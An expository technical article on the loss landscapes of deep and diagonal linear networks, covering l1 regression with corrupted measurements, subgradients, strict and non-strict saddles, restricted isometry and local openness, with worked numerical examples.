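# Deep linear models: when the true solution is not a minimum and restricted isometry does not help

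## Corrupted measurements, layered linear models and the kinds of solution

An ordinary linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. In a deep linear model, each coefficient is a product of weights from several layers, such as $u \times v$ or $u \times v \times w$, and training adjusts these factors rather than the coefficients. The extra layers add nothing to what the model can predict, but they change the shape of the loss, which measures the prediction error that training tries to reduce. The usual losses are convex in the coefficients, like a bowl with a single bottom. They are not convex in the factors, so an algorithm that moves downhill can encounter flat regions and saddle points (shaped like mountain passes) that were not there before.

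Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) point out in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* that linear networks are rarely used to solve real-world problems. Theorists study them because their loss is highly non-convex and resembles that of practical, non-linear networks. In the simplest kind, diagonal linear networks, each coefficient is a product of its own separate factors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study these networks in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* to learn which solution a training algorithm tends to reach when many fit the data equally well.

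A more demanding question is whether training recovers the coefficients that produced the data. If some of the data are wrong, a model that fits all of them perfectly has the wrong coefficients. Ma and Fattahi (2022) studied this question in *Blessing of Nonconvexity in Deep Linear Models*, for a regression problem with a minority of badly wrong measurements, and the set-up below is theirs. The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Blessing of Depth in Linear Regression*.

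### The measurements

There is an unknown vector $\theta^\star$ with $d$ entries, the ground truth. It is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Each of $m$ measurements combines a known input vector $x_i$ with the unknown one:

$$y_i = \langle \theta^\star, x_i \rangle + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. Every entry of every $x_i$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Ma and Fattahi also assume that $\theta^\star$ has no negative entries, which simplifies their analysis, and they believe that the results would hold without this assumption.

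A random subset of $pm$ measurements is corrupted and the rest are exact, whereas in textbook regression every measurement is slightly off. An example is a sensor that usually reads perfectly but occasionally returns garbage. The errors in the corrupted measurements are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, and for some positive constants $t_0$ and $p_0$, each error has size at least $t_0$ with probability at least $p_0$. This condition only requires the errors to be non-zero some of the time, and there is no upper limit on their size.

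Ma and Fattahi's motivating example has $d = 500$, $m = 300$ and $p = 10\%$, so 270 measurements are exact and 30 are wrong. With 500 unknowns and 300 equations, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit all 300 measurements, including the 30 wrong ones. A model with enough free weights to fit the data exactly, including the noise, is called over-parameterised.

### Why absolute error

The loss in this problem is the average absolute error, or $\ell_1$ loss, which is less sensitive to corrupted measurements than squared error. Suppose the unknown is a single quantity equal to 4, and four measurements of it give 4, 4, 4 and 104. The mean, 29, minimizes the total squared error, which is 7,500 there and 10,000 at the correct value of 4. The median, 4, minimizes the total absolute error, which is 100 there and 150 at 29.

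If the guess moves up from 4 by a small amount $s$, three of the absolute errors grow by $s$ and one shrinks by $s$, so the total rises by $2s$. Under absolute error, a reading's pull on the guess is the same however far away the reading is, so the three good readings outweigh the bad one. Under squared error, the pull grows with distance. If the bad reading were 1,000,004, the median, which minimizes absolute error, would still be 4, but the mean, which minimizes squared error, would be 250,004.

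Minimizing the sum of absolute errors is older than least squares, which Legendre published in 1805. Koenker, in *Quantile Regression*, traces it to Boscovich, who in the middle of the eighteenth century wanted to estimate how much the earth flattens at the poles from five measurements of the length of a degree of latitude. Boscovich proposed the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors, on condition that the errors add up to zero.

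In the four-number example, one number cannot match four conflicting readings, so the majority determines the estimate. In the over-parameterised example, the lowest possible loss is zero, and a predictor reaches it only by reproducing all the wrong values. Absolute error alone therefore does not protect against corrupted measurements once the model is large enough.

### Layers and their product

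The layered model in Ma and Fattahi's problem is the diagonal linear network. It has $N$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$, each with $d$ entries. Write $w_{n,j}$ for entry $j$ of layer $n$. The prediction for an input $x$ is

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \Bigl( \prod_{n=1}^{N} w_{n,j} \Bigr)\, x_j ,$$

so the coefficient vector is the entrywise product of the layers, written $w_1 \odot \cdots \odot w_N$. Training tries to minimise

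$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl| y_i - f_w(x_i) \bigr| .$$

With $N = 1$ this is ordinary regression with absolute error. With $N = 3$ and $d = 500$, 1,500 weights represent 500 coefficients. Zhao and colleagues use the same model with squared error, but they call it "deep" only when it has three or more layers, while here two layers are enough.

The name comes from the matrix version. A general deep linear network maps an input $x$ to $W_N W_{N-1} \cdots W_1 x$, where each $W_j$ is a weight matrix. Achour and colleagues study this form. If every matrix is diagonal, the network scales each coordinate of $x$ separately, and the product reduces to the entrywise one above.

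Matrix products also appear in low-rank matrix recovery, where the unknown is a matrix $X^\star$ of low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns. Each measurement has the form $y_i = \langle A_i, X^\star \rangle + \varepsilon_i$, where the known matrix $A_i$ plays the role of $x_i$. The usual model is a product of two factors, $W_1 W_2$, known as the Burer–Monteiro factorisation. Ma and Fattahi's experiments extend it to $W_1 W_2 \cdots W_N$ (the direction of the numbering is a convention). Low rank is the matrix analogue of sparsity, and the two coincide for diagonal matrices, whose rank is the number of non-zero diagonal entries.

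Many weight settings give the same product. If $d = 1$ and $\theta^\star = 4$, a two-layer model represents the truth at every point of the curve $uv = 4$, such as $2 \times 2$, $4 \times 1$, $8 \times 0.5$ or $(-2) \times (-2)$. Matrices allow even more freedom, because $W_1 W_2 = (W_1 G)(G^{-1} W_2)$ for any invertible matrix $G$. Any setting of the weights whose product equals the ground truth is a true solution. The loss depends on the weights only through their product, so all true solutions have the same loss, but how fast the loss changes nearby can differ between them.

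Coordinates where $\theta^\star$ is zero show this most clearly. With two layers, the entries $u$ and $v$ at such a coordinate must satisfy $uv = 0$, as both $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ do. Raising $v$ by 0.1 changes the product to 0.3 at $(3, 0)$ but leaves it at 0 at $(0, 0)$. We call a coordinate free if at most one layer has a zero entry there, so that changing one layer changes the product at first order, that is, in proportion to the size of the change. The coordinate is therefore free at $(3, 0)$ but not at $(0, 0)$.

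The balanced solution, a true solution in which every layer equals the entrywise $N$-th root of $\theta^\star$, will come up often. For $\theta^\star = (4, 0)$ and two layers, both layers are $(2, 0)$. The layers $(4, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$ also form a true solution, but an unbalanced one. With two or more layers, the balanced solution has no free coordinate where $\theta^\star$ is zero.

### Minima, stationary points and saddles

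The table lists the terms. Its two-variable examples that contain a 4 are the squared error of a two-layer model on one exact measurement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True solution | weights whose product is the ground truth | $(8, 0.5)$ when $\theta^\star = 4$ |
| Global minimum | a point with the lowest loss anywhere | $(2, 2)$ for $(uv - 4)^2$ |
| Local minimum | a point with the lowest loss in some neighbourhood of itself | $x = 3$ for the smaller of $\lvert x \rvert$ and $1 + \lvert x - 3 \rvert$ |
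| False minimum | a local minimum that is not global | the same $x = 3$: the loss is 1 there and 0 at $x = 0$ |
| Stationary point | a point where the gradient is zero, or where zero is among the subgradients | $x = 0$ for $x^2$, for $x^3$ and for $\lvert x \rvert$ |
| Strict saddle | a stationary point, not a local minimum, where the loss falls at second order in some direction | $(0, 0)$ for $u^2 - v^2$ |
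| Non-strict saddle | a stationary point, not a local minimum, where the loss falls only at higher order | $x = 0$ for $x^3$ |
| Benign landscape | no false minima, and the global minima are exactly the true solutions | $(uv - 4)^2$ when $\theta^\star = 4$ |

Researchers often call false minima "spurious" and stationary points "critical". Achour and colleagues do not count local maxima as saddles either. This makes no difference for the squared loss of a deep linear network, which has no local maxima under mild conditions.

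The two kinds of saddle need separate names because algorithms behave differently near them. At distance 0.01 from a saddle, a second-order fall in the loss is on the scale of 0.0001 and a third-order fall is on the scale of 0.000001, so the loss is nearly flat around a non-strict saddle. Achour and colleagues trained linear networks of depth 5 on random data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, starting each run at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly, but near non-strict ones it usually spent many passes through the data on a plateau. Someone watching the loss could mistake that plateau for a minimum.

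Absolute error adds a complication, since $|x|$ has a kink at 0 and no gradient there. A subgradient fills the gap. In the definition that Boyd, in *Subgradients*, gives, a number $g$ is a subgradient of $f$ at $x$ if

$$f(y) \ge f(x) + g\,(y - x) \quad \text{for all } y,$$

which means that the line with slope $g$ through the graph at $x$ never rises above the graph. For $|x|$ at a positive point the only such slope is 1, and at a negative point it is $-1$. At 0 every slope from $-1$ to 1 qualifies. Zero is among them, so 0 is stationary, and for a convex function this is the same as being a global minimum. A kink need not be stationary. The function $|x| + 2x$ also has one at 0, but its subgradients there run from 1 to 3 and the function goes on falling to the left.

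The loss of a layered model is not convex, so a line that touches the graph at a given point and stays below it everywhere may not exist. Ma and Fattahi therefore use the chain rule to compute subgradients. For $|uv - 4|$ at a point where $uv = 4$, the subgradients are $s \cdot (v, u)$ for every $s$ between $-1$ and 1. At $(8, 0.5)$ they are $s \cdot (0.5, 8)$, and $s = 0$ gives the zero subgradient.

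The subgradient method is gradient descent with any valid subgradient in place of the gradient. Its steps can increase the function's value. In an example of Boyd's, $(1, 2)$ is a subgradient of $|x_1| + 2|x_2|$ at $(1, 0)$, but subtracting $t(1, 2)$ from that point for small $t > 0$ raises the value from 1 to $1 + 3t$.

Second derivatives do not exist at kinks either, so strict saddles need a definition that does not use them. *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Low-rank Matrix Recovery?* (Ma and Fattahi, 2023) uses the largest drop in loss within distance $\gamma$ of a point, for small $\gamma$. If the drop is proportional to $\gamma$, the point is not stationary. If a stationary point has a drop proportional to $\gamma^2$, it is a strict saddle. For example, the origin is a strict saddle of $|u| - v^2$.

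In a benign landscape, the loss has no false minima and its global minima coincide with the true solutions. A loss can meet the first requirement without the second. Suppose the measurement in the table's example is corrupted, so that it reads 7 while the truth is still 4. The loss $(uv - 7)^2$ has no false minima, because its only other stationary point is a saddle at the origin. But its global minima lie on the curve $uv = 7$, which contains no true solution. Earlier theorems had shown that linear networks with nearly noiseless data have benign landscapes, but Ma and Fattahi consider this property much stronger than practice needs, since false minima do no harm if the algorithm never ends up in one.

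### Two meanings of "unidentifiable"

A quantity is unidentifiable if two different values of it fit the data equally well. Suppose we have a single measurement, with $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 4$. Then $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ all fit, and no algorithm can determine from this measurement alone which one is right. The weights of a layered model are always unidentifiable, since weights of $2$ and $2$ make the same predictions as weights of $8$ and $0.5$ on any data. This is harmless if only the product of the weights matters.

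Ma and Fattahi use "unidentifiable" differently, to describe a true solution whose weights encode the truth exactly but are not a minimum of the loss. Some true solutions are not stationary points either, so an algorithm that follows gradients or subgradients cannot settle at them, even if it starts there.

The data can determine the true solution even when the loss decreases away from it. For example, let $\theta^\star = (4, 0, 0)$, and measure with $x_1 = (1, 1, 0)$, $x_2 = (1, 0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1, 1)$. The correct measurements are all 4, but the third is corrupted and recorded as 14. Among vectors with a single non-zero entry, only $(4, 0, 0)$ agrees with two of the three readings. Anyone who knew that the truth had one non-zero entry and that at most one reading was bad could therefore identify it. But $(4, 0, 0)$ does not minimise the $\ell_1$ loss of one-layer regression. Moving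 from it in the direction $(-1, 1, 1)$ leaves the first two predictions unchanged and brings the third closer to 14, so the loss falls steadily until it reaches zero at $(-6, 10, 10)$.

### Restricted isometry

Sparsity rescues identifiability in the statistical sense if the measurements are spread out enough, and the standard way to say so is the restricted isometry property. Stack the input vectors as the rows of a matrix and divide by $\sqrt{m}$ to get $\Phi$. The property holds at sparsity $k$, with a constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1, if

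$$(1 - \delta)\,\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\Phi v\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\,\|v\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every } k\text{-sparse } v.$$

Here $\|v\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $v$, so the condition is that measuring a sparse vector nearly preserves its length. The difference of two $k$-sparse vectors has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so if the property holds at $2k$, two different $k$-sparse vectors never give the same error-free measurements.

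Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, credit the restricted isometry property to Candès and Tao. They proved that Gaussian measurements satisfy it with high probability once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k \log(d/k)$. For $d = 500$ and $k = 5$, $k \log(d/k)$ is about 23, so the bound is about 23 times the constant. *Restricted Isometries for Partial Random Circulant Matrices* (2010) cites lower bounds showing that the logarithm is necessary.

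For matrices, low rank replaces sparsity and the Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared entries, replaces length. Write $\mathcal{A}(X)$ for the list of the $m$ measurements $\langle A_i, X \rangle$, again divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Then the condition is

$$(1 - \delta)\,\|X\|_F^2 \;\le\; \|\mathcal{A}(X)\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\,\|X\|_F^2 \quad \text{for every } X \text{ of rank at most } r.$$

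If restricted isometry holds for matrices of rank $2r$, two matrices of rank $r$ are about as easy to tell apart from their measurements as from the matrices themselves (*An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations*, 2016).

Candès and Plan (2010), in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, showed that a constant times $r$ times the larger matrix dimension is a large enough number of Gaussian measurements, with no logarithmic factor. *On the Performance of Amplitude-Based Models for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2025) has the same order of growth, but uses the sum of the two dimensions. Not much improvement is possible, because Candès and Plan also showed that with fewer than $r(n_1 + n_2 - r)$ measurements of an $n_1 \times n_2$ matrix, there are always two different matrices of rank at most $r$ that give the same data. For a $40 \times 40$ matrix of rank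 2, the size in some of Ma and Fattahi's simulations, this threshold is 156, while the matrix has 1,600 entries.

As Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018) recount in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, restricted isometry also rules out false minima for matrices when the data are exact and $\delta$ is small enough.

With 300 measurements of 500 unknowns, the vectors whose measurements are all zero form a space of at least 200 dimensions, whatever the inputs. Restricted isometry guarantees only that this space contains no sparse vectors other than zero.

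## Saddle points and non-global minima created by multiplying layers

Write $f$ for the loss as a function of the coefficients and $F$ for the same loss as a function of the weights, which enter it only through their product:

$$F(W_1, \dots, W_N) = f(W_N \cdots W_1).$$

For the usual losses, $f$ is convex, so all its stationary points are global minima. But $F$ can be stationary at weights whose product is not a stationary point of $f$.

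### The gradient for one layer

Suppose layer $k$ changes from $W_k$ to $W_k + H$ while the other layers stay fixed. The product $A = W_N \cdots W_1$ then changes by exactly $W_N \cdots W_{k+1}\, H\, W_{k-1} \cdots W_1$. To first order, $f$ changes by the inner product of $\nabla f(A)$ with that matrix. Moving the outer factors across the inner product isolates $H$, and what stands next to it is the gradient for layer $k$:

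$$\nabla_{W_k} F = (W_N \cdots W_{k+1})^{\top}\; \nabla f(A)\; (W_{k-1} \cdots W_1)^{\top}.$$

An empty product counts as the identity matrix. In a diagonal network the formula separates into coordinates:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{n,j}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j} \prod_{l \neq n} w_{l,j}.$$

The gradient for a layer is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the other layers. It is zero if $f$ is stationary at the product of the layers, but it can also be zero when $\nabla f$ is not. For example, if every weight is zero, every layer's gradient is zero, whatever $f$ is.

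Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, name the two cases. A stationary point is "pure" if the product is itself a stationary point of $f$ on the set of products that the network can form, and "spurious" if it is stationary only because of the way the weights encode the product. Here "spurious" does not mean a false minimum, and spurious points are often saddles. If a setting of the weights is a pure stationary point, every other setting with the same product is also stationary. This need not hold for a spurious point. For example, with two scalar layers and $f'(0) \neq 0$, the weights $(0, 0)$ are stationary but the weights $(3, 0)$ are not, although both have the product 0.

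In a diagonal network, a stationary point of $F$ can have a non-zero $\partial f / \partial \theta_j$ only at a coordinate $j$ that is not free. So if all coordinates are free, the weights are stationary for $F$ exactly when their product is stationary for $f$.

### Two layers and three layers at the origin

Take a single exact measurement with value 1 and the loss $f(p) = \tfrac12 (p-1)^2$, which has one stationary point, $p = 1$. With two scalar layers the loss is

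$$F(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \nabla F = (w_1 w_2 - 1)\,(w_2,\, w_1).$$

The gradient is zero on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where the loss is $\tfrac12$. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, tells what kind of point the origin is. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction. At the origin

$$\nabla^2 F(0,0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

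with eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, so the origin is a strict saddle. If both weights grow together to $t$, the loss is $\tfrac12 - t^2 + \tfrac12 t^4$.

With three layers the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 w_3 - 1)^2$. Every second derivative has a weight as a factor, so the Hessian is zero at the origin. If all three weights equal $t$, the loss is $\tfrac12 - t^3 + \tfrac12 t^6$, which decreases as $t$ increases from zero, but only at third order. The origin is therefore a non-strict saddle.

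The three-layer loss also has stationary points away from the origin. If two of the three weights are zero, the gradient with respect to each weight has a zero factor, so $(a, 0, 0)$, $(0, a, 0)$ and $(0, 0, a)$ are stationary for every $a$. At $(a, 0, 0)$ with $a \neq 0$, the mixed second derivative with respect to $w_2$ and $w_3$ is $-a$, and the Hessian has eigenvalues $a$, $-a$ and 0. These points are therefore strict saddles. They lie on three lines that meet at the origin, which is a non-strict saddle.

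The same count of zeros classifies the saddles of any diagonal network with a convex and twice differentiable $f$. If $\partial f / \partial \theta_j$ is not zero at a stationary point, at least two layers must be zero at coordinate $j$. If exactly two are, moving both entries by $t$ with suitable signs changes coefficient $j$ by an amount proportional to $t^2$ and changes no other coefficient. This lowers the loss at second order, so the point is a strict saddle. If three or more layers are zero at every coordinate where the partial derivative is not zero, no direction lowers the loss at second order, and the saddle is non-strict.

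### Local minima when the loss is smooth

A saddle is harmful only if an algorithm stalls near it, but a false minimum would be worse. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, for squared error and under some conditions on the data, a linear network with two general weight matrices has no false minima. They conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths, showing that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The proof assumes that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, that the matrices $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank (the columns of $X$ are the inputs and those of $Y$ the targets), and that $YX^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} XY^\top$ has distinct eigenvalues.

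Kawaguchi also found that, as in the scalar example, every saddle is strict with two weight matrices, while with three or more there are saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. (Kawaguchi calls a network with two weight matrices "three-layer" because he counts the layers of units, not the matrices between them.) Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, simplified the argument and dropped the condition on eigenvalues, requiring only that $X$ and $Y$ have full row rank.

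Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, replaced squared error with any convex differentiable loss and made no assumptions about the data. They required every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, so that the product can be any matrix of the right size. In their central theorem, they proved that for any differentiable $f$, convex or not, $\nabla f(A) = 0$ at every local minimum of $F$. If $f$ is convex, $A$ is then a global minimum of $f$.

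The proof exploits the freedom in the weights. Suppose the output is at least as wide as the input (transposing all the matrices covers the other case). The gradient for the last layer gives the condition

$$\nabla f(A)\,(W_{N-1} \cdots W_1)^\top = 0.$$

If the lower layers send no non-zero input to zero, this equation gives $\nabla f(A) = 0$, which completes the proof. Otherwise, some hidden layer has a direction that no input reaches, because the layer is at least as wide as the input but the signals arriving there span fewer dimensions than the input has. Changing how the next matrix acts on this direction does not change the product, so the loss stays the same. If the change is small enough, the altered weights stay within the region where the original loss is lowest, so they are also a local minimum and have zero gradient. Subtracting the gradient condition at the original weights from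 the condition at the altered ones removes one matrix from the equation. Repeating this up to the last layer gives $\nabla f(A) = 0$.

The scalar model with three layers is a simple example of this argument. If the origin were a local minimum, then $(0, \delta, \delta)$ would also be one for every small $\delta \neq 0$, since the product is still 0 there. But the derivative with respect to $w_1$ at that point is $\delta^2 f'(0)$. So if $f'(0) \neq 0$, the origin is a saddle, even though its gradient and Hessian are both zero.

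### Which saddles are strict

For squared error, Achour and colleagues classified every stationary point, under the same assumptions on the data as Kawaguchi's. An example shows what the classification looks like. Let all layers be $2 \times 2$ and let the loss be the sum of the squared entries of $W_N \cdots W_1 - Y$ with

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At any stationary point, the product keeps some directions of the least-squares solution unchanged and sets the others to zero. Here the least-squares solution is $Y$, which has two directions, of strength 3 and 1, so there are four possible products.

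| Product at the stationary point | Loss | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero matrix | 10 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| diagonal $(0, 1)$ | 9 | strict saddle | strict saddle |
| diagonal $(3, 0)$ | 1 | strict saddle | strict or non-strict saddle |
| diagonal $(3, 1)$ | 0 | global minimum | global minimum |

A saddle can be non-strict only if the product is the best approximation to the least-squares solution among matrices of its rank. The diagonal matrix $(0, 1)$ fails this test because it has kept the weaker direction. Suppose all three layers equal it. Put a small $s$ in the upper right entry of $W_3$ and a small $t$ in the lower left entry of $W_1$. The product becomes

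$$\begin{pmatrix} st & s \\ t & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the loss becomes $(st - 3)^2 + s^2 + t^2$. With $s = t$ this is $9 - 4t^2 + t^4$. The off-diagonal errors cost $2t^2$ but the upper left entry gains $6t^2$.

At the diagonal matrix $(3, 0)$ the same perturbation does not lower the loss, because the missing entry is only 1. Let $W_3 = W_2$ be diagonal $(1, 0)$ and $W_1$ diagonal $(3, 0)$. Small entries $s$ in the lower left of $W_3$ and $t$ in the upper right of $W_1$ give the loss $1 - 2st + t^2 + 9s^2 + s^2t^2$, which is never below 1. Raising the lower right entries of all three matrices to $t$ does lower the loss, but only by about $2t^3$, and the saddle is non-strict. If $W_1$ is instead diagonal $(3, 1)$, the product is unchanged and the weights are still stationary, but the saddle is strict. Raising the lower right entries of just $W_3$ and $W_2$ to $t$ then lowers the loss by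 about $2t^2$.

Achour and colleagues express the distinction through ranks. If the weight matrices and $XY^\top$ are arranged in a cycle, removing any two weight matrices leaves two stretches of the cycle. Let $r$ be the rank of the full product. A saddle that passes the best-approximation test is non-strict exactly when, whichever two weight matrices are removed, the product along at least one stretch has rank at most $r$. It is enough for three weight matrices to have rank $r$, as in the example. With two layers, the condition cannot hold below the maximum rank, so all saddles are strict.

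### When a local minimum of the weights is a local minimum of the product

The theorems so far need a differentiable loss, which excludes the $\ell_1$ loss. *Learning Deep Models* (Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, 2018) covers it with an argument that does not use derivatives, based on a property called local openness. The map from the weights to their product is locally open at a setting $w$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that moving the weights by less than $\varepsilon$ from $w$ can reach every product that the network can form within $\delta$ of the product at $w$.

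Suppose the map is open at $w$ and $w$ is a local minimum of $F$. Then no weights within some radius $\varepsilon$ of $w$ have a lower loss. Because the map is open, there is a $\delta$ such that all products within $\delta$ of the current one come from weights inside that radius. None of these products has a lower loss, so the current product is a local minimum of $f$. If $f$ is also convex and the set of products the network can form is convex, the product is a global minimum and so is $w$.

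The proof puts no condition on $f$, which may have kinks or even jumps. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn illustrate the argument with $(w^2 - 1)^2$. The map $w \mapsto w^2$ is open onto the non-negative numbers, so the local minima at $-1$ and $1$ both map to local minima of $(z-1)^2$ over $z \ge 0$. The only such minimum is $z = 1$, which is global, so $-1$ and $1$ are global minima too.

Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, proved that openness is also necessary, in the sense that if a smooth parametrisation is not open at some point, there is a smooth cost function for which that point is a local minimum but its image is not. The opposite direction needs no condition, because the product depends continuously on the weights, so any weights whose product is a local minimum of $f$ are a local minimum of $F$.

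#### The entrywise product is open everywhere

In a diagonal network each coefficient has its own weights, so we need to look at only one coordinate, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and product $p$. Let $q$ be a target near $p$.

If $p \neq 0$, multiplying $w_1$ by $q/p$ changes the product from $p$ to $q$ and moves $w_1$ by $|w_1|\,|q - p| / |p|$, which is small when $q$ is close to $p$.

If $p = 0$, then $z \ge 1$ of the weights are zero. Let $c$ be the product of the others, or 1 if there are none. Give each of the $z$ zero weights the magnitude $|q/c|^{1/z}$ and choose the sign of one of them so that the product is $q$. The change is again small when $q$ is small, so the map is open here too.

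The weights may have to move much further than the product does. To reach the product 0.03 from $(3, 0)$, the second weight needs to move by 0.01. From $(0, 0)$ both weights must move to about 0.17, and from $(0, 0, 0)$ all three must move to about 0.31. Openness requires only that the distance the weights move shrinks to zero as $q$ does, however slowly.

The products of a diagonal network fill all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, which is convex, so a diagonal network of any depth has no false minima under any convex loss. This covers the regression problem with corrupted measurements, whatever the inputs and errors, because the $\ell_1$ loss is convex in the coefficients. It also means that a true solution is not a local minimum if its loss is above the lowest possible value.

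A different result of Levin and colleagues applies to saddles. A parametrisation maps stationary points to stationary points, for every differentiable cost, exactly where first-order changes of the weights produce every first-order change possible in the image. For a diagonal network, this means that every coordinate is free. Levin and colleagues also study when a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature must have a stationary image. This holds everywhere for a product of two matrices but fails for linear networks with three or more layers. In the scalar example, for instance, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin, while $f'(0) = -1$. Guarantees for deeper models must therefore use some property of the particular loss.

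#### Matrix products are not open everywhere

A matrix product reuses each weight in several entries, and this can put nearby products out of reach. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn give the example

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix with $\delta$ in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, so some pair of factors produces it. But no nearby pair can, because the first entry of $W_2$ would have to be non-zero. Since both entries of $W_1$ stay close to 1, the lower left corner would also be non-zero.

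When the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, matrix multiplication is open at a pair of factors exactly when both factors have the same rank as their product. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, and Levin and colleagues, prove this in equivalent forms. The example fails this condition because one factor has rank one and the product has rank zero. The condition holds when both factors are zero, and also when the product has the full rank that the hidden layer allows, a case that Lu and Kawaguchi had already used in their proof.

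By contrast, Nouiehed and Razaviyayn proved that the symmetric product $W W^\top$ is open everywhere onto its range, which consists of positive semidefinite matrices. If $W$ has at least as many columns as rows, that range is convex, so every local minimum of a convex loss of $W W^\top$ is global, even if the loss is not differentiable.

For a particular loss, the product map may not need to be open at every point. Laurent and von Brecht's theorem holds for wide matrix networks, although their product map is not open everywhere. In these networks, non-openness can create spurious local minima only when the loss is not convex or not smooth. Laurent and von Brecht give the example $f(x, y) = x^2 - y^2$, with a scalar $W_1 = c$ and a column $W_2 = (a, b)$. The product is $(ac, bc)$, so the loss is $c^2(a^2 - b^2)$. The point $c = 0$, $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ is a local minimum, since $a^2 > b^2$ nearby,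 but the product there is the origin, where $f$ has a saddle.

### False minima from a loss with kinks

Laurent and von Brecht use the same two layers to show that their theorem needs a differentiable loss. Let

$$f(x, y) = |x| + (1 - y)_+ - 1,$$

where $(z)_+$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. This function is convex. Its lowest value is $-1$, which it takes wherever $x = 0$ and $y \ge 1$, and the layered model reaches it with $c = 1$ and $(a, b) = (0, 1)$.

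Now consider $c = 0$ and $(a, b) = (1, 0)$. The product is $(0, 0)$ and the loss is 0. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each move by at most $\tfrac14$. Then $bc$ is below 1, so the loss is

$$F = |a|\,|c| - bc \;\ge\; \tfrac34 |c| - \tfrac14 |c| \;=\; \tfrac12 |c| \;\ge\; 0.$$

No nearby weights have a negative loss, so the point is a local minimum. Its loss is 1 above the lowest value, so it is not a global minimum.

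From the origin, $f$ falls if $y$ rises while $x$ stays at 0. When $a$ is near 1 and $b$ is near 0, small changes to the weights cannot produce this move, because $c$ multiplies both entries of the product and any rise in $y$ changes $x$ by at least three times as much. When $c = 0$, the loss is 0 for every $(a, b)$, but the points with $|a| > |b|$ are false minima and those with $|b| > |a|$ are not minima. At $(a, b) = (0, 1)$, for example, raising $c$ lowers the loss. A path of constant loss therefore connects the false minimum to points where the loss can fall, but the subgradients with respect to $a$ and $b$ are zero along it, so the subgradient method does not follow it.

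The proof for smooth losses fails here because $f$ has a kink at the origin, where its subgradients are the vectors $(s, -1)$ with $s$ between $-1$ and 1. The condition for $W_1$ is that $as - b = 0$ for some allowed $s$. At $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, the choice $s = 0$ satisfies it. The next step of the proof would change $b$ to a small $\delta$, which leaves the product unchanged. If the gradient were fixed at $(0, -1)$, this change would violate the condition and give a contradiction. But the subgradient with $s = \delta$ satisfies the new condition, so there is no contradiction.

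A plain $\ell_1$ loss has the same defect. Suppose $f$ is replaced by $|x| + |y - 1|$, the total absolute error when the two entries of the product are measured exactly as 0 and 1. Near the origin $|y - 1|$ equals $1 - y$, so the same calculation applies. The weights $c = 0$, $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ are a false minimum with loss 1, although the weights $c = 1$, $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ fit the data perfectly. If the two entries had separate weights, as in a diagonal network, the loss $|u_1 v_1| + |u_2 v_2 - 1|$ would have no false minima, because entrywise multiplication is an open map. So the result for diagonal networks does not extend to matrix networks with the $\ell_1$ loss in general.

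### False minima from narrow layers

The openness criterion also needs the set of possible products to be convex. This fails if some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, because the product then has rank at most that layer's width, and matrices of bounded rank do not form a convex set. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have rank one, but their average, half the identity, has rank two.

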